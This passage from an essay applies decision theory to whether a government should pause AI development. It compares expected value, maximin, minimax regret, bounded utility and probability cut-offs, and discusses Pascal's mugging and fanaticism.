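A larger future would lower the break-even probability further. However unlikely someone thinks a hard world is, a pause becomes the better choice if the future is valuable enough.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* starts from a deliberately conservative estimate that the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Critics think an argument that gives so much weight to so small a change in risk could justify anything, and they often call it a Pascal's mugging.

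### Pascal's mugging

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number can be large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

The mugger can raise the stakes much faster than the threat loses credibility. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, but a very short description can name an enormous number. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do this calculation and act on it. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory account of what was wrong with the argument.

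*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing the money. Larger sums don't tempt him either, since he doubts that the mugger has them. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). After hearing this, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so he expects to gain almost 100 days and hands it over.

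Pascal's mistake may have been to give the same probability for every promise, whatever its size. If he had thought a promise of 10¹⁸ days a thousand times less credible than one of 10¹⁵, the larger promise would have been worth no more to him than the smaller. Someone who doubts that humanity will ever have 10¹⁶ descendants can resist Bostrom's figure in the same way. The philosopher Dylan Balfour thinks the two arguments are closely alike. His *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who exploits one of Pascal's descendants by citing research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

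### Why maximin and minimax regret are more exposed

Expected value is the usual target of this charge, but it at least gives an improbable state less weight. Maximin and minimax regret count every state in the table in full, however improbable. The next table shows how much a pause must save in the hard world to justify losing 10 points in the easy one.

| Probability of a hard world | Expected value | Minimax regret | Maximin |
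|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 7 | more than 60 | more than 10 | more than 0 |
| 1 in a million | about 10 million | more than 10 | more than 0 |
| 1 in a trillion | about 10 trillion | more than 10 | more than 0 |

Someone using minimax regret would have given Bostrom's mugger the wallet much earlier than Pascal does. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal refuses an offer to pay back 100. Refusing has a regret of 90 if the mugger is honest, and paying has a regret of 10 if he is lying, so minimax regret recommends paying, even though the expected repayment is only about a tenth of a livre. Maximin recommends keeping the wallet, because the worst result of paying is to lose it. But Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people instead of promising a reward. If paying would be sure to prevent the killings, maximin recommends paying him, however unlikely the threat is to be real.

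The economist John Harsanyi made the same complaint about ordinary life in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He describes someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight that might crash, so maximin forbids taking it, no matter how safe flying is or how much better the job is. Anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street. If the jobs are worth 90 and 100 and death is worth 0, minimax regret also forbids the flight, because the largest regret is 90 for flying and 10 for staying. Expected value forbids it only if the chance of a crash is above 10 percent.

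Rawls could answer that he never meant maximin for cases like flying, where a traveller has good statistics on crashes. That answer is fair for flights but helps less with superintelligence, where the lack of statistics is the reason for using maximin and also makes it hard to say which dangers are too remote to list.

Remote dangers can also count against a pause. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity will strike during a four-year pause is well below 1 in 10 million. Suppose that only a superintelligence could deflect one. If alignment is easy and such an asteroid is on its way, pressing on would be worth 100 and pausing 0. Adding this state to the standing table raises the largest regret of pausing from 10 to 100, while the largest regret of pressing on stays at 60. Pressing on is now the better choice under minimax regret, and the two options tie under maximin,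 even though the expected value of a pause changes by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study infrastructure planners who use minimax rules to avoid assigning probabilities. When planners choose a single quantity, such as how much capacity to build, at most two scenarios determine the answer. A government choosing the length of a pause could therefore list a thousand futures and still have its choice determined by two. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

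### Why a plausibility test needs a probability

Users of both rules therefore need a test that keeps the mugger and the asteroid out of the decision table, as Gardiner recognised when he required threats to be realistic. Manski calls the list of states subjective but not arbitrary, since research can combine plausible theory with data to give it a partly objective basis. Theory and data are enough to rule out magic powers, but they help much less in deciding how improbable a world where alignment is hard must be before a government can ignore it.

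Suppose one government ignores any state less likely than 1 percent, another ignores any state less likely than 10 percent, and both put *p* at 5 percent. Under maximin, the first pauses. The second has only the easy world left in its table, so it presses on. Once it includes a plausibility test, maximin is also a rule for pausing when *p* is above some threshold, but unlike *p*\*, this threshold doesn't depend on how much a pause would lose or save.

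A government could avoid percentages by asking whether anyone can explain how the catastrophe would happen, or whether anything similar has happened before, but it would still have to decide how good the explanation or how close the precedent must be. That amounts to judging how likely the threat is, and a government that can judge this has some of the information that maximin was supposed not to need.

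In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) accept that decision theory does not explain how to decide which states are possible. They also consider their earlier advice to use a "realistic" set of states too vague to apply. They now propose replacing the choice between possible and impossible with a degree of membership from 0 to 1, and multiplying the regret in each state by that state's degree.

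If the easy world has a degree of membership of 1 and the hard world a degree of *m*, the weighted regrets in the standing table are 60*m* for pressing on and 10 for pausing. The government should pause if *m* is above 1/6. This matches the break-even probability of 1/7, which is odds of 1 to 6. Dominitz and Manski insist that degrees of membership are not probabilities, since they need not add up to 1. But with two acts and two states, they always lead to the same choice as probabilities in the same proportion. If a pause saves ten million points, a degree of one in a million is enough to justify it, so when the stakes are vast, a tiny degree of membership can decide the choice just as a tiny probability can.

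The two methods can differ when there are more states. Suppose there are ten separate ways for the world to be hard, each with a degree of 1/10. The largest weighted regret of pressing on is only 6, so the government presses on. Someone who used the same weights as relative probabilities would add up the ten dangers and find pausing better by a wide margin. Weighted regret can therefore miss a serious danger made up of many small ones.

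Maximin remains open to the charge even when payoffs are weighted. The worst weighted payoff in the standing table is 60*m* for pausing and 0 for pressing on, so pausing ranks higher at any degree above zero. Dominitz and Manski drop weighted maximin after finding that it can violate basic requirements, such as the requirement to ignore states with a degree of zero.

They also allow for a state that nobody has thought of, and they limit how much better or worse one act could be than another in that state. Suppose the state has a degree of 1/1,000. If pressing on could be at most 5,000 points worse than pausing, its weighted regret is 5, which is too little to justify a pause that loses 10. If the limit is 50,000 points, the weighted regret is 50, and the government should pause. With no limit, any degree above zero would justify pausing.

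### Whether the danger from AI is a tiny probability

The simplest reply is that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are in percents, not millionths. The median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5 percent, which is 50,000 times one in a million. At 5 percent, a pause breaks even if it saves 19 times as much in the bad case as it loses in the good case. At 20 percent, it only has to save four times as much. The ratio in the standing table is six, so a government that puts the probability at 20 percent should pause even if it leaves the value of a vast future out of the calculation.

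These estimates are poorly founded, but that doesn't support a figure of one in a million. A government would need to be almost certain that alignment is easy to put *p* that low, and neither experiments on current models nor any accepted theory justifies such confidence. Someone who distrusts all the numbers and refuses to give one has no basis for calling the probability tiny.

A second reply is that societies often take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and few people think them foolish for it. Lewis (2023), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, uses the example of airline pilots. The chance of an engine failure on a typical flight is perhaps between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on well under one in a million flights. Pilots still train for engine failures and plan for one before take-off. Most people admire pilots for doing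 this, even though a pilot who skipped the planning would probably get away with it.

Expected value explains these precautions. Suppose a measure removes a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that would kill 200 people. At $9 million per statistical life, the measure is worth $1,800 a flight, or $9 a passenger. A briefing costs less than that. Grounding the aircraft would cost far more, and nobody proposes it. Lewis's example therefore shows that one-in-a-million risks deserve some weight, but not that they justify a large sacrifice. An AI pause is closer to grounding the fleet than to holding a briefing. Airlines can also estimate their risks from millions of flights a year, while nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

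### When caution can lose the same future

The calculation that gave a threshold of one in a million included future generations in what a pause might save, but assumed that a pause in the easy world would lose only 10 points. A pause could also lose the whole future, because enforcing it might start a war, a temporary halt might become permanent, or an engineered pandemic might end civilisation before superintelligence was there to prevent it.

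Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of this in the easy world. With the future worth 15 million points, *c* rises from 10 to about 15,000, while *b* is still ten million. The threshold is then about 0.15 percent, or 1,500 times as high as before. It also stops falling as the future gets larger, because *c* and *b* now grow together. If *f* is the chance that a pause loses the future in the easy world, the threshold approaches

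*f*/(*f* + *s*).

(A pause that fails in the hard world needs no extra term, since the rescue chance, *s*, already allows for it.)

| Chance that a pause loses the future (*f*) | Lowest threshold, *s* = 2/3 | Lowest threshold, *s* = 1/10 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 13% | 50% |

Someone who puts *p* at 5 percent and the rescue chance at two thirds should still pause if *f* is below about 3.5 percent. Someone who puts *p* at one in a million should press on even if *f* is also one in a million, because a pause would then be more likely to lose the future than to save it.

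A commenter made the same point in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, observing that AI safety work with a small chance of averting doom also has a small chance of causing it. Most people in the field apparently believe that some respected projects increase the danger, but they disagree about which ones.

Counting the future on both sides only partly answers the charge. Vast stakes no longer automatically favour a pause, but very small differences in probability can still outweigh everything else. If a pause's chance of saving the future exceeded its chance of losing it by a thousandth of a percentage point, the difference would be worth 150 points, more than the 100 points for aligned superintelligence without delay in the standing table. Anyone who gives future generations their full weight in expected value therefore has to compare two small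 and poorly known probabilities, and the losses to people now alive hardly matter.

### The chance of making a difference

A high estimate of the danger doesn't show that any particular act will reduce it, as Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. In the paper's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but that is no reason to pay, because the decision depends on the probability that paying changes the result, and the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

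For a government that can bring about a pause by deciding on one, that probability is *p* × *s*. If *p* is 20 percent and *s* is two thirds, it is about 13 percent, which is not tiny. The break-even formula already accounts for this probability.

A single donor is in a very different position. If a gift has a 1-in-10-million chance of bringing about the same pause, it has about a 1-in-75-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is close to the change in risk that Bostrom valued at 100 million lives. Even if a hard world were certain, the chance would be only 1 in 15 million. The donor also gives up the money whatever happens, whereas a government that tries and fails to negotiate a pause loses little.

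The donor may still not need to count future generations. A 1-in-75-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth slightly more than 100 lives in expectation, which would be a very good result for most gifts. But the figure of 1 in 10 million was a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 10 billion, the gift would save about a tenth of a life in expectation. It would then look impressive only if the donor counted Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, and that reasoning is very like Pascal's.

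Thornley thinks individuals' chances are high enough to escape the objection, because the outcome is still open and most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. The short chain of acquaintances is weak evidence, since influence can shrink at every step and the essay doesn't estimate how much is left at the end. A researcher with a promising method or an adviser to a head of government has a better chance than a small donor.

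A commenter on Thornley's essay replies that tiny contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by 1 in 75 million, together they lower it by 1 in 7,500, which in expectation saves about a million people now alive. It would be strange to approve of the joint effort but call every contribution to it irrational. But this reply assumes that the joint effort has a reasonable chance of success. If no campaign could bring about a pause, all 10,000 donations would achieve nothing, just as paying 10,000 muggers achieves nothing if none of them has magic powers.

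Another commenter points out that people who cite a high probability of doom are often discussing what society or the United States should do, not one person. Thornley accepts that if the risk is high, the world or the US government plausibly has a high chance of averting it. That is less clear for a government whose rivals would carry on regardless. If its pause had only a one-in-a-million chance of rescuing a hard world, a *p* of 50 percent would give it a 1-in-2-million chance of making a difference. Much like the donor, it would then need to value the future at more than ten million to justify losing 10 points.

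## Ways to limit the weight of tiny probabilities, and what they cost

Suppose a government also counts everyone who might live in future generations, and adds 150 billion points to the standing table wherever alignment succeeds. A pause still loses 10 points in the easy world, but it now gains about 100 billion in the hard one, so it has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 1 in 10 billion. At a *p* of 1 in a billion, the expected gain is 100 points, ten times the loss. This ignores the chance that the pause itself causes the loss of that future value. Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid letting such small probabilities decide the choice, but all of them have consequences that are hard to accept.

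### What fanaticism claims

The thesis behind the conclusion is fanaticism, which has a positive form about gains and a negative form about losses.

- Positive: for any finite gain *x* and any probability *ε* above zero, there is a finite gain *y* so large that a chance *ε* of *y* is better than *x* for certain.
- Negative: for any finite loss *x* and any probability *ε* above zero, there is a finite loss *y* so large that a chance *ε* of *y* is worse than *x* for certain.

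A government that pauses at one in a billion relies on the negative form, because it accepts a small loss to avoid a remote chance of an enormous one. Maximising expected value leads to both forms if outcomes can be good or bad without limit, since *y* only has to exceed *x*/*ε*.

Denying the positive form means holding that, for some sure gain and some small probability, no prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Denying the negative form means holding that some sure loss is worse than a small enough chance of any loss, however large. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses "anti-fanaticism" for the claim that a rational person must set such limits. Permissivism is the view that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism.

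Most people find fanaticism absurd when they first hear of it. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*, 2020) gives that reaction little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason to distrust intuition about small probabilities, but fanaticism still needs an argument in its favour.

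### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, present their main argument as a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working, and the person accepts. The next ticket is worth 100 years and is again 0.1 percent less likely to work. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny increase in risk, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

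Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must therefore be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, the whole series of trades is worth making, which is positive fanaticism. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not worth making, however much it increases the prize and however little it increases the risk. On a non-transitive theory, each trade is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

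The same steps work for losses. Losing 10 points for certain seems less bad than a 99.9 percent chance of losing 100, which seems less bad than a 99.8 percent chance of losing 1,000. After about 20,700 steps, the probability is below one in a billion, but the loss is a number with more than 20,000 digits. The argument therefore shows that some loss is large enough to justify a pause at one in a billion, but not that a loss of 150 billion points is large enough. Someone could accept fanaticism and still press on at that probability.

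Someone who gives up transitivity can lose money repeatedly. If they approve of every trade but prefer the first ticket to the last, they would pay to swap back and could then start the same trades again.

Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 lives in 99 of every 100 cases in which the raffle succeeds, and 999 in the other. The next version raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. When the raffle succeeds, each version nearly always saves ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory that prefers the original raffle to this one must reject at least one of the improvements.

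Recklessness has its own problem with gambles that have no largest prize. Suppose a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ happy lives if that first happens on flip *n*. Someone who maximises expected value without any limit values this gamble, the St Petersburg game, above every possible prize. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes how to exploit such a person. The player starts with a version of the game that gives one extra life. Whatever the result, the player would then pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh play of the ordinary game. Foreseeing this, the player pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer, although refusing it later would have cost nothing. Philosophers call a series of choices that leads to a sure loss in this way a money pump.

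### Putting a limit on value

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to give utility an upper and a lower limit. Once a prize's utility is close to the upper limit, multiplying the prize by ten adds almost no utility, so the devil's later offers are no longer attractive.

This can make enormous differences count for less than trivial ones. In one of Kosonen's examples, a coin toss brings either many happy lives or one headache. A second gamble brings vastly more happy lives or two headaches. If the lives in the first gamble bring utility close to the upper limit, the extra lives in the second add less utility than the extra headache removes, so the first gamble is better. The lower limit is worse, since it can make a gamble with vastly more miserable lives the better one because it might also give one more person a lollipop.

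Suppose a government deciding whether to pause counts the losses of people now alive in full but caps the value of everyone who comes later at a million points. Pausing then saves about 670,000 points in the hard world. If the probability of the hard world is one in a billion, the expected gain is less than a thousandth of a point, so the government should not pause. If the probability is 5 percent, the expected gain is more than 33,000 points, so it should still pause. The cap would have to be below 195 points to change the answer at 5 percent, which is about twice the value of aligned superintelligence to people now alive.

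The result is very different if the government puts the limit on the value of the world as a whole, as bounded utility normally does. Let utility be

*u*(*x*) = 1,000,000*x*/(1,000,000 + *x*),

which rises almost one for one at first and levels off at a million. In the easy world the future is so valuable that utility is already close to the limit, and losing 10 points lowers it by less than a billionth of a unit. In the hard world a pause still saves about 670,000 units. The threshold therefore falls from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 1.5 quadrillion, and the limit makes the government far more willing to pause for a remote danger.

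This is an example of a general problem that Tarsney identifies. Bounded utility limits how much people will give up for a small chance of a wonderful outcome when they could have a good one for certain, but it doesn't necessarily limit how much they will give up to make an already probable wonderful future slightly more likely.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this by arguing that people live only once, so they have good reason to avoid a choice that will very probably make their lives go badly, even if its expected value is high.

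A cut-off changes the decision only if it is higher than the probability in question. Monton would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game for money, and Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* infers from this that his cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. One in a billion is about two million times larger, so a government with Monton's cut-off would still pause, while one with a cut-off of one in a million would press on.

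| Limit | Lowest *p* that justifies a pause | *p* = one in a billion | *p* = 5% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | Pause | Pause |
| Future people capped at 1 million points | 1 in 67,000 | Press on | Pause |
| Future people capped at 100 points | 7% | Press on | Press on |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 10 billion | Pause | Pause |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Press on | Pause |

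What the simplest cut-off ignores depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. An analyst who divided a 5 percent danger into 100,000 equally likely varieties would bring each below one in a million, and the government would ignore all of them. Tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. But it makes tiny differences in probability decisive near the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities are also vulnerable to money pumps, and regards this as a difficult challenge for the view.

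If everyone ignores probabilities below a cut-off, a society can forgo a good chance of survival, as in a case that Rethink Priorities credits to Chappell and Kosonen. An asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each fire a missile, at moderate expense, with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If they all fire and the chances are independent, they have a 63 percent chance of success. But if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires.

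Tail discounting can avoid that failure because it ignores extreme outcomes, not small changes in their probability. So it still lets a donor give enormous weight to a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, it is too high for the donor to ignore catastrophe as an extreme outcome, and every reduction in that probability counts in full, even one of 1 in 300 million.

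To limit the donor's reasoning, one would have to ignore small changes in probability too. Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone would always accept a one-in-a-million change in the probability of any outcome in exchange for a sure gain of 1 point. There are a million equally likely states, and each trade adds 1 point in every state but removes a million points from one state, a different one each time. The person accepts every trade as an improvement. After a million trades, each state has gained and lost a million points, so the person is back at the start. The proof needs only very weak assumptions, such as that any outcome could be at least slightly better.

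### Rounding down when the evidence is too coarse

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, defends a more limited form of rounding down. There may be no good reason to ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a fair lottery, because that probability is known. But a one-in-a-billion chance that a stranger has magic powers is only a rough expression of doubt. If our evidence is too coarse to distinguish that probability from zero, just as a ruler marked in centimetres can't distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm, we may treat it as zero when we decide.

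This makes the cut-off less arbitrary by tying it to how precise the evidence is. It also gives a reason to ignore such probabilities without requiring different rules of rationality for small numbers. Monton adds that people should not make life-changing decisions that a tiny adjustment to their probabilities would reverse.

The remedy is least convincing for one-sided catastrophes. In its asteroid example, Rethink Priorities supposes that a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. It is better to act on a higher figure, because rounding up would at worst waste the price of a missile, while rounding down could mean losing the chance to save humanity. If *p* had the same range and a pause could not itself cause a disaster, the same reasoning would favour pausing. At 1 in 900 million, the expected gain from pausing would be about 111 points, against a loss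 of 10.

Rounding down is more reasonable if mistakes in both directions could be catastrophic. A government might have equally vague reasons to think that a pause would save the future and that a pause would destroy it. It could then set both possibilities aside and decide based on the gains and losses it can estimate. But this does not justify ignoring a 5 percent danger. Even if the evidence is too coarse to distinguish 5 percent from 10 percent, the government can't treat the danger as zero unless the evidence is also too coarse to distinguish 5 percent from zero.

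### Events that nobody can affect

Wilkinson's strongest argument for fanaticism is that anyone who rejects it must let distant events influence their choices. This seems absurd, because what happened in ancient Egypt should not affect which of two charitable donations is better today if neither can change it.

The argument relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that few decision theorists dispute. An option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Kosonen gives a version of the argument in which the distant events take place on another planet, which can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose one act saves one life for certain, and another has a 10 percent chance of saving 11. Someone cautious might choose the first. Suppose also that between 0 and 10 people will live on the other planet whatever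 we do. There is a 10 percent chance that nobody will live there, in exactly the cases where the risky act would succeed, and a 9 percent chance of each number from 1 to 10.

| Total lives | Safe act | Risky act |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The risky act now dominates because its probabilities are the same as the other act's, except that one percentage point has moved from 1 life to 11. So the cautious person must switch to the risky act because of a planet that neither act affects. The same construction works for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving slightly more than a billion lives.

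Wilkinson shows that the distant events don't have to be connected with the gamble. If we are uncertain enough about how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient world, a long shot that we would otherwise reject can become dominant. Years of research might remove that uncertainty. If our ranking of two acts never depends on a known past, we can predict that we would then return to the safe act whatever we discovered. Until the research is done, we would have to choose the long shot anyway.

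This is a serious objection to cut-offs and limits, but it doesn't prove fanaticism. Kosonen points out that if fanaticism is true, two of the principles behind the argument conflict in the St Petersburg game. One is stochastic dominance, and the other is that an option can't be better overall if it would be no better whatever we learned. A defender of fanaticism could restrict the second principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but would then have to explain why it is compelling only for those gambles.

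### A range of permissible attitudes

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, rejects both the most comprehensive form of fanaticism and the most comprehensive form of anti-fanaticism. The first implies that the St Petersburg game is better than every prize it can pay, and the second leads to the circle of a million trades. Between these extremes, people can rationally hold a range of attitudes. For example, they may have bounded utility or no settled preference between a safe option and a long shot, as long as they avoid dominated series of choices.

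In practice, the range is narrower than it seems, because Tarsney lets distant events influence decisions, which Wilkinson finds absurd. Nobody knows how many people and animals have lived or how well their lives went. If all their welfare counts, our uncertainty about the total value of the world is equivalent to at least billions of human lives. With that much uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value often stochastically dominates its rivals. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

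This argument has a limit, which depends on how large the sure gain is compared with the background uncertainty. Let the spread be the width of the middle half of the possible values of everything we can't affect. If the spread is far larger than the sure gain, and extreme values are likely enough, a long shot with a vast prize dominates when its probability of success is above roughly

sure gain/spread.

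Suppose the spread is a trillion lives. A donor who could save one life for certain should then prefer a long shot at saving humanity's future if its chance of success is above about 1 in a trillion. The 1-in-75-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is far above that threshold, so a cautious attitude to risk would not justify the donor in refusing it.

A pause requires a much larger sacrifice. The standing table treats the delay as being as bad as a 10 percent chance of losing everything, which for the 8 billion people now alive is equivalent to losing 800 million lives. Dividing 800 million by a trillion gives a threshold of about 1 in 1,250. At a *p* of 5 percent, a pause has a 3.3 percent chance of saving the future, which is above the threshold, so stochastic dominance requires it. At a *p* of one in a billion, the chance is far below the threshold, and a government may pause or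 continue without being irrational.

These results depend on the spread, which nobody can measure well. If the spread were only 10 billion lives, a loss of 800 million would be too large relative to it for stochastic dominance to require a pause, even at 5 percent. The argument also assumes that the effects of the decision should be added to the welfare of everyone who has ever lived. A government that considers only the consequences of its own acts has no such background uncertainty, so its attitude to risk could still determine what it does.
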